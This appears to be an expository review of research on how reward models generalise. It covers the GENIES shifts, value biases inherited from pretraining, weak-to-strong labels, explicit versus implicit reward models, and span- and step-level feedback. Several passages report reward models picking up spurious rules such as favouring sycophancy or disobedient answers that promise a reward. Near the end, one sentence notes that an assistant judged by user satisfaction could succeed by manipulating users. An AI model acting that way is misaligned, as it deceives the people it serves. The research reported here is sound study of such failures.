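The 69 shifts fall into two groups. The "extreme" shifts make a large change, such as to the subject (from programming to US history), the difficulty, the language, or the quality of both responses. The "probing" shifts test whether the reward model has learned a particular wrong rule. In one, the chosen response is always the shorter one in training and always the longer one in the test. Others test whether the model favours flattery, popular misconceptions or human-like errors in logic.

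### Elicitation and differential elicitation

Accuracy alone is hard to compare across targets. The language model may know little about one subject, and another may be easy without any training. Clymer and colleagues define two measures to allow for this:

elicitation = S / T

differential elicitation = (S − Z) / T

S is accuracy on the target after training on the source. T is the accuracy of the best available method when trained on data like the target's, and is used as a stand-in for what the model can do. Z is the accuracy of a "zero-shot" rule, which needs no training and picks the response to which the original language model assigns the higher average log probability per token.

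Suppose S is 72%, T is 90% and Z is 54%. Elicitation is 72/90 = 80%, and differential elicitation is (72 − 54)/90 = 20%. If the zero-shot rule had also scored 72%, differential elicitation would be zero, because training on the source would have added nothing.

Guessing does not score zero on either measure. In this example, a coin flip would have an elicitation of 56%. If Z were 10%, it would also have a differential elicitation of 44%, only because the zero-shot rule was so bad. It therefore helps to compare both measures with what guessing would give.

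The paper's most striking transfer result is less impressive when measured by differential elicitation. After training on Python problems, LLaMA-30B reached 84% accuracy on US history questions (90% according to one table caption), an elicitation of 87%. But the paper's other figures imply that the zero-shot rule scored about two thirds on the same questions, so differential elicitation was roughly 18%.

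### Good transfer and wrong rules

Transfer between distant tasks was often good. Training on ordinary Python gave 96% elicitation on problems in an altered version of the language. Training on easy Raven's matrices, puzzles that involve completing a pattern of shapes, gave 75% accuracy on much harder ones.

Transfer from easy to hard tasks was less reliable in other subjects. On hard programming problems, the model trained on easy ones did slightly worse than the zero-shot rule. Success on puzzles is also hard to interpret, because a small amount of training can teach a new procedure. The smaller LLaMA-7B reached 99% on hard ordering puzzles after training on them, and Clymer and colleagues suspect it learned a method specific to those puzzles. A reward model could likewise learn a method for shape puzzles without learning any general idea of following instructions.

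The probing shifts suggest that the reward models usually had not learned any such concept. The table shows how reward models trained on narrow skills performed on the probing tests.

| Training task | Test | Accuracy | Zero-shot accuracy | Accuracy with target data | Elicitation | Differential elicitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python | Questions that invite common misconceptions | 58.8% | 40.7% | 93.9% | 63% | 19% |
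| Python | Instructions to give a wrong answer | 42.4% | 18.4% | 95.2% | 45% | 25% |
| Mathematics | Offers of a reward for disobeying | 45.6% | 48.3% | 91.9% | 50% | −3% |
| Shape puzzles | Reasoning questions that tempt people into mistakes | 13.2% | 36.8% | 100.0% | 13% | −24% |
| Shape puzzles | Sycophancy | 94.4% | 51.6% | 96.8% | 98% | 44% |

The Python model in the first two rows had the same training as the model that did well on history. The model trained on shape puzzles chose the tempting mistake on 87% of the reasoning questions. Its excellent result on sycophancy is probably an accident, since shape puzzles contain nothing about flattery.

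In a simplified version of one test, the instruction forbids capital letters but mentions that an answer in capitals would earn $100. The paper reports that LLaMA-30B preferred blatantly disobedient answers here after training on a mixture of general instructions and exam questions. However, the paper's figures imply that the model chose the disobedient answer about 50% of the time, so it couldn't tell obedience from disobedience but didn't consistently favour the reward either.

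The same model failed much more clearly when the instruction asked for a wrong answer to a science question. The figures imply an accuracy of roughly 10%, so it nearly always chose the true answer. In the training data, the true answer was normally also the one that followed the instruction, and the model apparently learned to favour true answers.

In the length test, the model trained on pairs in which the shorter response always won. It then chose the shorter response almost every time, although the longer one was now correct. For most of the shifts the researchers examined this way, replacing six of the 650 training pairs with pairs from the target completely changed the result. But the model kept following the length rule even when a tenth of the training pairs contradicted it. Training loss still fell to nearly zero, so the model may have memorised the exceptions without giving up the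 rule, much as Verhoeven and colleagues found with short replies in PRISM.

### Larger models and other training methods

Clymer and colleagues compared LLaMA models from 7 to 30 billion parameters, along with a 3-billion-parameter OpenLLaMA. Larger models transferred better across the extreme shifts and beat the zero-shot rule by a wider margin, but on average they did no better on the probing shifts. Greater capability evidently helped the reward models judge unfamiliar subjects, but it didn't help them choose the intended rule from several that fitted the training data.

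The researchers then picked 15 difficult shifts as a benchmark and tried seven methods. The best, Mass Mean Shift, finds a direction in the network's internal activations without retraining the network. It does this by subtracting the average activations for bad responses from the average for good ones. It then chooses whichever of two new responses has activations further along that direction.

Mass Mean Shift had an average differential elicitation of 12% on the benchmark, compared with 4% for low-rank adapters and −1% for guessing. A method that matched the accuracy of training on the target would have scored 48%. Even Mass Mean Shift was near or below chance on 6 of the 15 shifts.

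Its lead over adapters is also smaller than it looks. The researchers chose the 15 shifts partly because ordinary training did badly on them, which puts adapters at a disadvantage. Across all the extreme shifts, the two methods tied at 7%. In the benchmark's shift-by-shift results, about two thirds of the lead comes from the length test.

### Whether predictability was the learned cue

The reward model tended to make the same mistakes as the zero-shot rule, which picks the more predictable response. Averaged over all targets, the reward model chose the response that followed the instruction 66% of the time, but it agreed with the zero-shot rule 70% of the time. Two rules that were each right 66% of the time, with unrelated mistakes, would agree on only 55% of pairs. Across the shifts, the accuracies of the reward model and the zero-shot rule had a correlation of 0.7.

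One possible explanation is that both did well where the language model knew the subject. But accuracy after training on target data was close to 100% for most targets and hardly correlated with transfer accuracy.

Another possible explanation is that predictability was a spurious feature. There are many more ways to get an answer wrong than right, so wrong answers tend to be harder to predict. In the source data, the more predictable response was correct in 78% of pairs for the extreme shifts and 67% for the probing ones. A reward model could have learned this correlation from the labels and applied it everywhere.

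Clymer and colleagues tested two consequences of that explanation. If the reward model had learned to follow predictability, it should have done so more when predictability worked better in training, and so shared more of its mistakes with the zero-shot rule, but the correlation was only 0.2. The researchers also trained reward models on datasets in which the *less* predictable response was usually correct. A model that relied on predictability would have learned to prefer surprising text, so its accuracy on new targets should have been high where the zero-shot rule's was low. They found no correlation between the two accuracies.

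The paper acknowledges that the second check is not decisive. Some of those datasets were narrow, with the same words recurring in most of the preferred responses, so the reward model could have relied on those words instead of predictability.

The reward model also had no initial preference for predictable text. Its output layer started out random, so swapping the "good" and "bad" labels would have reversed what it learned. The paper therefore suggests that reward models more easily learn features that are common in pretraining data. A language model is trained on a lot of text by helpful, agreeable and knowledgeable people, and it must represent those qualities well to predict that text. When the labels fit both "follows the instruction" and "resembles a helpful person", the reward model may learn the second first. It would then tend to choose predictable text without measuring predictability.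 The researchers describe their evidence for this as weak.

### Scoring every word in the vocabulary

If pretraining makes some features easier to learn than others, reward models built on different language models should disagree even after training on the same preferences. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) found this kind of disagreement among ten openly available reward models. Four were built on Google's Gemma 2 and six on Meta's Llama 3 family, and nine of the ten ranked in the top twenty on RewardBench.

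The researchers gave each reward model the prompt "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and used it to score every token in its vocabulary as the answer. A token is a word or a fragment of one. Gemma's vocabulary has about 256,000 tokens and Llama's has about 128,000. Because they scored every token, the results did not depend on which answers a language model produced.

One developer had trained reward models on both families. The highest-scoring token was "LOVE" for its Gemma-based model and "freedom" for its Llama-based one. The Gemma-based model gave its lowest scores mostly to violent words and slurs, while the Llama-based model gave its lowest mostly to scraps of computer code. Both also gave very low scores to some ordinary words for minority groups. The researchers think these words appeared disproportionately often in rejected training responses, which would make their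 presence a spurious feature with obvious potential for harm.

On its own, the choice of language model accounted for 27% of the variation in how closely the reward models' rankings agreed. Its effect shrank when the researchers also included each reward model's place on RewardBench. The coefficients were then 0.05 for the language model and 0.69 for RewardBench place. The two factors are hard to separate in this sample because the three highest-placed reward models all started from Gemma.

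Christian and colleagues also found that common English words tended to score higher than rare ones. After they controlled for how positive or negative each word was, this held in eight of the ten models when the question asked for the worst thing ever, in five when it asked for the greatest and in only two when it asked for the best. They suspect that the preference comes from pretraining. The finding resembles the one in GENIES, but it is not a direct test of the same idea, because a common word can still be an improbable answer to a given question.

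### Values that come from the base model

Most of the same researchers followed this up in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, using ten reward models from the same two families. They wrote 54 versions of the question, half about the best thing and half about the worst. They used word lists that psychologists had compiled and validated, instead of reading through the top answers. One list covers agency, meaning individual goals and achievement ("success", "skills"), and another covers communion, meaning relationships ("love", "friends").

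For questions about the best thing, Llama-based reward models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based ones did, and Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. The pattern reversed for questions about the worst thing. The differences were moderate (Cohen's d between 0.40 and 0.43). On average, the ten highest-scoring tokens of the Gemma-based models included five communion words and no agency words. Those of the Llama-based models included 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words, so these models also favoured communion among their top tokens, but less strongly.

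The researchers found the same difference in the language models themselves. They compared how probable Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B considered each word as an answer, and the pattern appeared both in the versions trained to follow instructions and in the earlier versions with pretraining alone. To find the largest differences across the whole vocabulary, they scored each token by

½ (p + q) × (log q − log p),

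where p is its probability under Gemma and q its probability under Llama. The first factor keeps irrelevant tokens out. A word with p = 0.2 and q = 0.6 scores 0.4 × 1.10 = 0.44. A meaningless fragment whose probability rises from one in a billion to one in a million has a much larger ratio, but scores only about 0.000003.

On the "greatest thing" question, "Freedom" came first and "Love" came second from last, ahead only of a formatting symbol. The researchers repeated the comparison for 21 pairings of Gemma and Llama models, ranging from 1 to 70 billion parameters. "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all of them, and the gap generally grew with model size.

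### How much preference data it takes to remove the bias

Published reward models differ in their training as well as their starting point, so the researchers also trained their own. They started from small Gemma and Llama models and used identical data and settings for both. With about 77,000 Skywork preference pairs, the gap between the Gemma-based and Llama-based reward models was widest early in training, narrowed, and then levelled off about a third of the way through without closing. With another dataset, Unified Feedback, removing most of the gap took roughly 100,000 pairs.

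That number doesn't apply to every case. A reward model built on Alibaba's Qwen2.5-3B favoured communion even more than the Gemma one did, and the gap between it and the Llama model remained after 106,000 pairs, the most tested. A published pair of Gemma-based and Llama-based reward models still differed greatly after more than 630,000 pairs. Their developers had added a penalty that preserves the language model's ability to generate text, which may also have preserved its leanings.

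Annotators who compare chatbot replies probably seldom have to choose between love and freedom, so their labels provide little information about how to score such words. The scores then depend largely on the reward model's inductive bias, much of which here comes from the pretrained model. The experiments don't show that either family's ranking is wrong, since the researchers did not compare it with what the annotators would have chosen. One-word answers are also very different from the long replies that reward models usually score.

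The results support the general idea in GENIES that pretraining influences which of several possible rules a reward model learns. They can't show whether reward models respond to predictability in particular. Each language model's reward models gave higher scores to the words that the language model assigned higher probability, but this would also happen if the reward models were responding to meanings that pretraining had made prominent.

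### Learning from a weaker model's labels

GENIES was meant to prepare for a time when people can't judge what AI systems produce. Weak-to-strong generalisation is another way to study the same problem. A small "teacher" model stands in for the limited human supervisor, and a larger "student" model is trained on the teacher's labels. Researchers hope the student will learn what the labels are meant to measure without copying the teacher's mistakes.

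Le, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, tested whether what the student learns carries over to other preference datasets. They used three datasets about helpfulness and three about harmlessness. For each one, they trained a small reward model on half of the training data, had it label the other half, and trained a larger reward model on those labels. The student received the teacher's probability q that the first response was better, and minimised

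−q log p − (1 − q) log(1 − p),

where p is the student's own probability. A teacher that is only 55% sure therefore passes on its doubt. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025) instead keeps only which response the weak model scored higher.

The table shows label accuracy for Llama models, with a 1-billion-parameter teacher and an 8-billion-parameter student, all trained on the human preference dataset HelpSteer3. Anthropic Helpful is the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF.

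| Reward model | HelpSteer3 | Anthropic Helpful | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher, original labels | 74.0% | 53.0% | 63.9% |
| Student, teacher's labels | 75.7% | 54.4% | 68.7% |
| Student, teacher's labels, anchored | 77.6% | 61.2% | 71.8% |
| Larger model, original labels | 79.3% | 61.0% | 73.5% |

The ordinary student beat its teacher on HelpSteer3, which is the usual sign of success, but it was barely better than guessing on Anthropic Helpful. A model of the same size trained on Anthropic Helpful's own labels scored 72.6% there, 18.2 points higher than the student. Learning from the teacher's weak labels accounts for only 6.6 points of this gap. The other 11.7 points remain even when the model trains on HelpSteer3's original labels.

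Averaged over all transfers between datasets, the ordinary student scored 6.37 points below a model trained on the target's own labels. With the source's original labels, the gap was still 5.22 points, so better supervision of the same examples would have closed less than a fifth of it.

Part of the gap may come from differences between the datasets rather than a fault in the reward model. Preferred responses average 389 tokens in HelpSteer3 and 56 in Anthropic Helpful, and UltraFeedback's labels come from GPT-4's ratings instead of people. Movva and colleagues found that annotators in different datasets can also reward opposite things. Le and colleagues accept that their experiments can't separate these causes.

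### Keeping the pretrained features

Le and colleagues suspect that training on one dataset pushes out general features that the language model already had. Their remedy, ANCHOR, keeps a frozen copy of the original model during training and adds a penalty proportional to the average squared distance between the frozen and trained models' internal representations of each response. The penalty discourages large departures from the original representations while still letting the trained model adapt to the labels.

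Anchoring reduced the average gap on other datasets from 6.37 points to 5.45. It removed most of the part due to weak labels, which fell from 1.15 points to 0.23, but did little to reduce the part due to moving between datasets. Anchoring also helped the reward models choose among several answers, with anchored students picking the best of four UltraFeedback responses 2.2 points more often than ordinary ones.

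The weakest of the three penalties tested gave the best results, and the most successful model was not the one that stayed closest to the original. Stopping training early or using smaller adapters also helped the Llama student, but less.

One transfer failed even with anchoring. A Qwen3 student trained on HelpSteer3 scored 56.8% on Anthropic Helpful, below its teacher's 59.4%. The larger Qwen3 model, trained on HelpSteer3's original labels, did little better at 58.4%. The best result came from an earlier method, SEAM. In SEAM, the untrained strong model writes rationales based on general principles, and the weak model then chooses the label. SEAM's student scored 67.6% on Anthropic Helpful but only 64.2% on HelpSteer3, where the ordinary student scored 72.7%. For this pair of datasets, learning HelpSteer3's preferences more closely seems to have made the model worse at predicting the choices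 of Anthropic Helpful's annotators.

Anchoring may also preserve the language model's value biases along with useful features from pretraining. It resembles the penalty used in the published reward models whose Gemma and Llama versions still disagreed about agency and communion after training on 630,000 pairs. The accuracy figures wouldn't reveal such biases, because Le and colleagues measured only how well their reward models predicted labels.

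## Explicit and implicit reward models trained on the same data

Two reward models can start from the same language model, train on the same labels with the same Bradley–Terry loss, and still generalise differently, because they compute their scores in different ways. *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compares two common types.

An explicit reward model is the paper's name for a scalar reward model. Its output layer takes h(x, y), the list of numbers that represents the prompt x and the response y inside the language model, and multiplies it by learned weights u:

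r_explicit = u · h(x, y).

The score of an implicit reward model is

r_implicit = β × ln(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)),

where π is the language model in training, π_ref is usually a frozen copy of it from before training, and β is a fixed number. If training makes a response 20 times more probable, its score is about 3.0β. A response whose probability hasn't changed scores zero. The probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so the score is a sum with one term per token.

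Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a chatbot on preference labels without a separate reward model. It minimises the Bradley–Terry loss on an implicit score, so every chatbot trained this way is also an implicit reward model that can score responses.

### The gap that needed explaining

Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, trained explicit and implicit reward models from three language models on three preference datasets. On held-out pairs from the training dataset, the explicit model was more accurate in 52% of the comparisons, so neither type had a clear advantage. On other datasets, the explicit model was more accurate in over 90% of the comparisons, by about 3 percentage points on average and at most 7.

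The implicit model could do worse than the explicit model on other datasets even when it had learned its own dataset better. With Gemma-7B trained on HH-RLHF, the implicit model scored 75.3% on held-out pairs and the explicit model 71.7%, but on other datasets the implicit model scored 66.3% and the explicit model 68.3%. The explicit model did not always generalise better. With Gemma-2B trained on LMArena conversations, the implicit model was about a percentage point ahead on two of the five other datasets.

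Lin and colleagues also used each type of reward model to label a chatbot's new responses for two further rounds of DPO. Adjusted for length, the win rate against GPT-4 was 13.9% for the chatbot trained on the explicit model's labels and 11.1% for the one trained on the implicit model's labels.

### Whether generating is harder than judging

One explanation is that an implicit reward model has a harder task to learn. It can raise the score of a correct answer only by raising that answer's probability, so it seems to have to learn to produce correct answers as well as recognise them. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, use a similar idea to explain why reinforcement learning with a reward model tends to produce better policies than training directly on the preference labels. They argue that a simple reward model is easy to learn from preference data,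 and that reinforcement learning then only has to search among policies that are optimal for simple reward models.

Razin and colleagues prove that this idea doesn't explain the gap in accuracy. An implicit model's score for a response depends on the factor by which training has changed that response's probability. The model can score every correct response at least δ above every incorrect one without the total probability of correct responses rising by more than a factor of exp(δ/β). With δ = 0.05 and β = 0.01, that factor is about 148. If the original model had a one-in-a-trillion chance of producing a correct answer, the trained model could judge every answer correctly and still have less than a one-in-six-billion chance of producing a correct one.

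The proof shows only that such a model exists, so the researchers also ran an experiment to see whether training would find one. Each prompt described a network of ten points and the links between them. The chosen response was a Hamiltonian cycle, a route that visits every point once and returns to the start, and the rejected response was an ordering of the points that didn't form one. Checking a route is easy, but finding one is believed to be hard in large networks. After training on 1,000 pairs, the implicit model reached a label accuracy of 99.3% on new networks, and the explicit model reached 98.0%. The implicit model never produced a correct route when asked for one, even for networks it had trained on.

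This is one artificial task, but it is a clear counterexample to the claim that judging well requires generating well. Razin and colleagues accept that the difficulty of generating may still account for the differences between policies that Swamy and colleagues set out to explain.

### How one training pair changes other scores

Razin and colleagues base their own explanation on how a single training step on one pair changes the score of a response outside the pair. To simplify the algebra, they assume that the hidden representations stay fixed and training changes only the last layer.

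In the explicit model, a training step moves the weights u towards the representation of the chosen response, h⁺, and away from that of the rejected one, h⁻. The score of a new response with representation h changes by

ηg × h · (h⁺ − h⁻),

where η is the learning rate and g = σ(r(rejected) − r(chosen)), which is larger when the model gets the pair wrong. The words of the new response matter only through h. If the language model represents "certainly" much as it represents "yes", a step that raises the score of "yes" also raises that of "certainly".

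The implicit model's last layer has separate weights for each token in the vocabulary. These weights produce a number for each token, called its logit, and the model turns the logits into probabilities. A training step that favours "yes" over "no" after the same prompt raises the logit of "yes" and lowers that of "no". It doesn't change the weights for "certainly" or "nope", because neither word is in the pair.

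Suppose the four words have probabilities of 40% ("yes"), 30% ("no"), 20% ("certainly") and 10% ("nope"), and that the step moves the two logits by 0.1 each. For the explicit model, suppose that ηg is 0.1 and that the words have the representations (1, 0), (0, 1), (0.9, 0.2) and (0.1, 0.8). To a first approximation, the scores change as follows:

| Response | Role in the training pair | Change in explicit score | Change in implicit score |
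|---|---|---|---|
| yes | chosen | +0.10 | +0.09β |
| no | rejected | −0.10 | −0.11β |
| certainly | none | +0.07 | −0.01β |
| nope | none | −0.07 | −0.01β |

The explicit model now scores "certainly" above "nope". The implicit model has learned nothing about which is better. It has lowered both by the same amount, only because the probabilities must still add up to one.

With longer responses, the implicit model's change is a sum over every combination of a token in the new response and a token in the training pair. Each combination counts for more when the text before the two tokens has similar representations, and it is multiplied by

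[1 if the tokens are the same, otherwise 0] − p − q + s.

Here p is the probability of the new token in the training token's position, q is the probability of the training token in the new token's position, and s measures how much the model's predictions for the two positions overlap. For "certainly" and the chosen "yes", this is 0 − 0.2 − 0.4 + 0.3 = −0.3. A negative value means that raising the score of "yes" lowers the score of "certainly". The value tends to be negative when either token would fit in the other's place, and a good paraphrase contains many such tokens. Training can therefore lower the score of a response that means the same as the chosen one, or raise the score of one that means the same as the rejected one.

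### The theorem and its assumptions

Razin and colleagues turn the four-word example into a theorem. It assumes that the representations stay fixed, that every training response is a single token, that both types can rank all the training pairs correctly, and that the learning rate is small enough. Both types then fit the training data perfectly. But when a test compares two single-token responses that never appeared in training, the implicit model gives them equal scores, however long it trains. Its accuracy on such pairs is 50%, because a tie counts as half right.

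The explicit model can do better, but only if the language model's representations are well organised. During training, the explicit model's weights converge to the direction that separates the chosen responses from the rejected ones by the widest margin. The model eventually ranks a new pair correctly if the better response lies further along that direction than the worse one. If the language model's representations of "certainly" and "nope" were not ordered correctly along it, the explicit model would have no advantage.

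Real responses have many tokens, most of which also appear in the training data, and developers usually train the whole network. The theorem therefore identifies a possible cause of the gap without showing how large the effect is in practice. The experiments drop both of the theorem's restrictions.

### Paraphrases of "yes" and "no"

In the first test of wording, prompts asked whether the model agreed with a statement. The chosen responses agreed ("In my view, the answer is yes") and the rejected ones disagreed ("My judgement: no"). Razin and colleagues trained explicit and implicit reward models on 80 prompts, starting from four small language models, and tested them on those prompts and 40 new ones.

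With the original responses, both types of model were right every time. When the researchers substituted paraphrases, such as "My response would be certainly" and "I lean toward nope", the explicit models were still always right, but the implicit models' accuracy fell to 2.2% on the training prompts and 1.9% on the new ones. The implicit models had learned a preference between particular strings of words, which reversed when the words changed.

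The choice of paraphrases may have exaggerated the reversal. All the agreeing paraphrases begin with "My", as do two of the four rejected training responses and none of the chosen responses. Training would therefore have lowered the implicit score of any response that begins with "My". This supports the paper's explanation, because the model is still relying on tokens, but 2% is a poor estimate of the result for paraphrases that share no tokens with the training data.

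### Paraphrase, translation and new subjects

The larger experiments used six language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, each trained three times. The researchers trained on 2,000 UltraFeedback pairs and tested on 200 held-out pairs. To test the effect of a change in wording, they had GPT-4.1 rewrite the test responses with as few of the original words as possible, or translate them into French or Spanish. Another language model checked the 400 paraphrases and flagged only 9 as possibly changing the meaning. To test the effect of a change in subject, the researchers used mathematics and code.

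| Test | Kind of shift | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | none | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| UltraFeedback, paraphrased | wording | 68.7% | 57.9% |
| UltraFeedback, French | wording | 64.5% | 61.6% |
| UltraFeedback, Spanish | wording | 66.2% | 61.2% |
| RewardBench mathematics | subject | 51.3% | 73.7% |
| RewardMATH | subject | 59.4% | 59.3% |
| RewardBench code | subject | 75.4% | 83.0% |

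The explicit models were more accurate on every version of UltraFeedback, but their accuracy didn't fall any less when the wording changed. Paraphrasing lowered accuracy by between 6 and 7 points for both types, while translation lowered it by about 10 points for the explicit models and about 3 for the implicit ones. Most of the gap between the two types was already present on the original test pairs. Razin and colleagues attribute that gap to wording too, since held-out responses use different words from the training responses even without being rewritten. That explanation is plausible, but these figures alone don't establish it.

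Training on 1,000 pairs from RewardMATH, a set of mathematics problems, gave stronger evidence because both types scored 97% on held-out pairs from that dataset. The researchers treat RewardBench's mathematics questions as a change of wording, though the two datasets may also differ in other ways. On those questions, the explicit models scored 98.8% and the implicit ones 51.5%.

When the models were tested on a different subject from the one they were trained on, the implicit models often did better. On code, they outperformed the explicit models in 13 of 18 comparisons after training on UltraFeedback and tied in the other five. After training on mathematics, they did better in 16 of 18. Neither type transferred from mathematics to chat, where average accuracies were between 43% and 49%. The explanation based on tokens gives no reason to expect explicit models to do better when the subject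 changes, but it also doesn't explain why implicit models would. The paper leaves that question open.

### Which part of the design matters

The two types differ in other ways that could have caused the gap. An implicit score depends on the representation at every token, while an explicit score normally uses only the last one. The implicit score also involves a reference model, which the explicit score does not. Razin and colleagues tested these differences by building an explicit model that averages the representations of all the tokens and an implicit model with no reference model. The pattern of results stayed the same, although they ran this check on only one language model.

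They also tried a simple generative reward model, which receives the question and the response, followed by "Is the answer correct (Yes/No)?" Its score is the probability of "Yes". This model has no added layer, yet it behaved like the explicit ones, with 66.6% on the reworded UltraFeedback pairs and 91.8% on RewardBench mathematics after training on RewardMATH. Like them, it reads the response before giving a score, whereas the implicit model's score is the probability of the response's own words.

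Published reward models show a similar difference. On the style preferences that Zhou and Li tested, a DPO-trained Llama 3.1 8B model scored 55.4% on pairs, about 9 points below the older Skywork model built on the same base. The two models were trained on different data, so the comparison isn't controlled.

### How well the explanation fits the earlier results

The token explanation fits some of Lin and colleagues' findings better than others. As it predicts, the explicit model was more accurate in a controlled test that used prompts from UltraFeedback but responses from a different language model. The explicit model was also more accurate when the models were trained on summaries of Reddit posts and tested on summaries of news articles, but there the subject changed as well as the wording.

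The two papers reach different conclusions about mathematics and code. When Lin and colleagues trained Gemma-2B on UltraFeedback, the explicit model scored 83.0% on RewardBench's reasoning questions, which cover both subjects, and the implicit one scored 71.7%. When they trained it on LMArena conversations, the explicit model scored 62.0% and the implicit one 73.6%. Which type does better on a new subject therefore seems to depend on the training data.

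The amount of training data may also matter. On held-out UltraFeedback pairs, Razin and colleagues found a gap of 10.6 points after training on 2,000 examples, while Lin and colleagues found gaps of less than 3 points after training on roughly 100,000. A larger dataset leaves fewer words and phrases unseen, so it should reduce the harm from relying on tokens. Neither paper tested this by varying dataset size.

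In the agreement experiment, the labels fitted two rules equally well, one favouring responses that agree and the other favouring responses with particular words. The explicit models generalised by the first rule and the implicit ones by something close to the second, so how far a preference transfers depends on how the model computes its score as well as on the labels. Explicit models could also generalise preferences that rest on bad reasons. If annotators had chosen confident-sounding answers, and the language model represented confidence consistently, an explicit model could apply that preference to new wording just as easily.

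## Feedback on spans, steps and written reasons

A preference label compares whole responses, so a reward model can fit it using any feature that differs between them. If an annotator instead marks the third sentence of a response as false, the response's total length, general tone and author can't predict which sentence is marked, because they are the same for every sentence. Feedback on parts of a response therefore rules out many of the shortcuts that preference labels allow, but not cues that vary from sentence to sentence.

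### Marking errors in an answer

For *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023) paid workers to mark errors in answers that T5-large, an older language model, had written from supplied passages. The workers looked for irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent text, facts that the passages didn't support, and missing information. They often disagreed about where an error began and ended, but agreed reasonably well about which sentence or clause contained one.

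The researchers trained a separate reward model for each type of error. The relevance model judges each clause and the factual model each sentence, giving +1 for no error and −1 for an error. The completeness model scores the whole answer, and learned from pairs of answers with the Bradley–Terry loss. During policy training, the reward at token t is

r_t = Σ w_k × R_k(segment) − β × log(p_t / p_t,initial),

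where the sum covers every segment that ends at token t, w_k is the weight of reward model k, and the last term is the usual KL penalty. The main weights were 0.3 for relevance, 0.5 for facts and 0.3 for completeness. A relevant but false one-clause sentence therefore earns 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2 before the penalty, and a relevant and true one earns +0.8.

For comparison, the same workers also gave ordinary preferences, which took about as long (six minutes per question). On 200 test questions, people found the answers from span-level training more complete in 19.5% of cases and less complete in 9.5%. The answers also contained fewer factual errors. For overall quality, people preferred them in 61 cases (30.5%) and preferred the other answers in 49 (24.5%), a difference that could easily be due to chance.

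The completeness model picked the more complete answer in 70.9% of pairs, while the ordinary reward model predicted people's overall preference in only 57.2%. These are different tasks, so the gap isn't evidence that the completeness model learned better reasons for its choices. Wu and colleagues suggest that overall quality is more ambiguous than completeness, which would make overall preferences harder for any model to predict.

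A second experiment isolated the effect of location. A toxicity classifier scored text from 0 to 1, and one policy received a single reward of 1 minus the score of its whole output. Another was rewarded after each sentence by the amount the score fell, or penalised by the amount it rose. If the score goes from 0 to 0.1, then 0.6, then 0.5, the rewards are −0.1, −0.5 and +0.1. Their sum, −0.5, differs from the whole-text reward of 0.5 only by a constant. Apart from this constant, both policies had the same total reward from the same classifier, but toxicity fell from 0.192 to 0.081 with sentence rewards and to 0.130 with the single reward. Knowing the location helped the policy learn, although the classifier's basis for scoring was the same in both cases.

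Separate reward models also let developers choose how to trade one quality against another. The table shows the effect of changing only the relevance weight, as measured by the reward models themselves.

| Relevance weight | Clauses judged relevant | Sentences judged factual | Completeness score | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 63.7% | 76.0% | −0.23 | 75 |
| 0.3 | 51.3% | 81.6% | 0.14 | 99 |
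| 0.2 | 42.5% | 86.0% | 0.24 | 110 |

When the researchers removed the relevance model, the policy copied long stretches of the passages. Without the factual model, it answered directly but invented facts.

Splitting the score doesn't guarantee that each part measures what its name suggests. The factual model made many of its mistakes on sentences that paraphrased the passages instead of copying them. A model that partly relied on copied wording would make these mistakes, and would also reward a policy for copying. Wu and colleagues did not test whether their model relied on copied wording.

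### Judging each step of a solution

Mathematical solutions divide naturally into reasoning steps, so feedback can be finer than a single judgement of the whole solution. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) compared two kinds of reward model on primary-school maths problems. An outcome-supervised reward model learns to predict whether a solution's final answer is right, while a process-supervised one learns to predict whether the steps so far are right.

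A model can reach the right answer through wrong steps. In one problem, a model had to work out how many face masks a man uses in two days. It correctly found that he uses six a day, wrote that "there are 2 days in a day", and multiplied to get the correct answer of 12. The researchers therefore measured final-answer error and reasoning error separately. Final-answer error is the share of problems answered wrongly, and reasoning error is the share of correctly answered problems whose solution contains a bad step.

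| What the policy learned from | How the solution was chosen from 96 | Final-answer error | Reasoning error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Human-written solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Final answers | Outcome reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Human-written solutions | Outcome reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Human-written solutions | Process reward model | 14.1% | 3.5% |

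The first two policies had similar final-answer errors but very different reasoning errors. The two reward models hardly differed on either measure. The 4.4% could be anywhere from 0.6% to 8.3%, and the 3.5% from 0.5% to 6.5%, depending on how the researchers treated disagreements between raters.

The outcome reward model reduced reasoning errors although it was trained without step labels. Its predictions agreed with human step labels 85% of the time, and with the outcome labels it had trained on only 77% of the time. Some difference is expected on earlier steps. If the first mistake comes at step four, the outcome label counts steps one to three as incorrect too, and a model that has read only those steps can't predict the mistake. But the pattern was similar for the last step alone, when the model had the whole solution.

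Uesato and colleagues suspect that the model found checking the steps easier than working out the answer, which made the reasoning the easiest way to predict outcome labels, even though those labels contain no reasons. They warn that mathematics may be unusual because bad reasoning seldom leads to a right answer. By contrast, an assistant judged by user satisfaction could do well by manipulating its users.

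Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, found a much larger benefit from step labels. They built their reward models on GPT-4 and used MATH, a harder set of competition problems. Annotators provided about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions, stopping at the first mistake in each. The researchers mostly showed annotators solutions that had a wrong final answer but a high score from the current reward model, because the model had certainly misjudged these.

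The process reward model scores a solution by multiplying the probabilities that each step is correct. Three steps at 0.99, 0.95 and 0.40 give a score of 0.38, so one doubtful step is enough to give the whole solution a low score. Choosing the highest-scoring of 1,860 solutions per problem gave the correct answer on 78.2% of 500 test problems. An outcome reward model trained on about ten times as many solutions did only slightly better than a majority vote.

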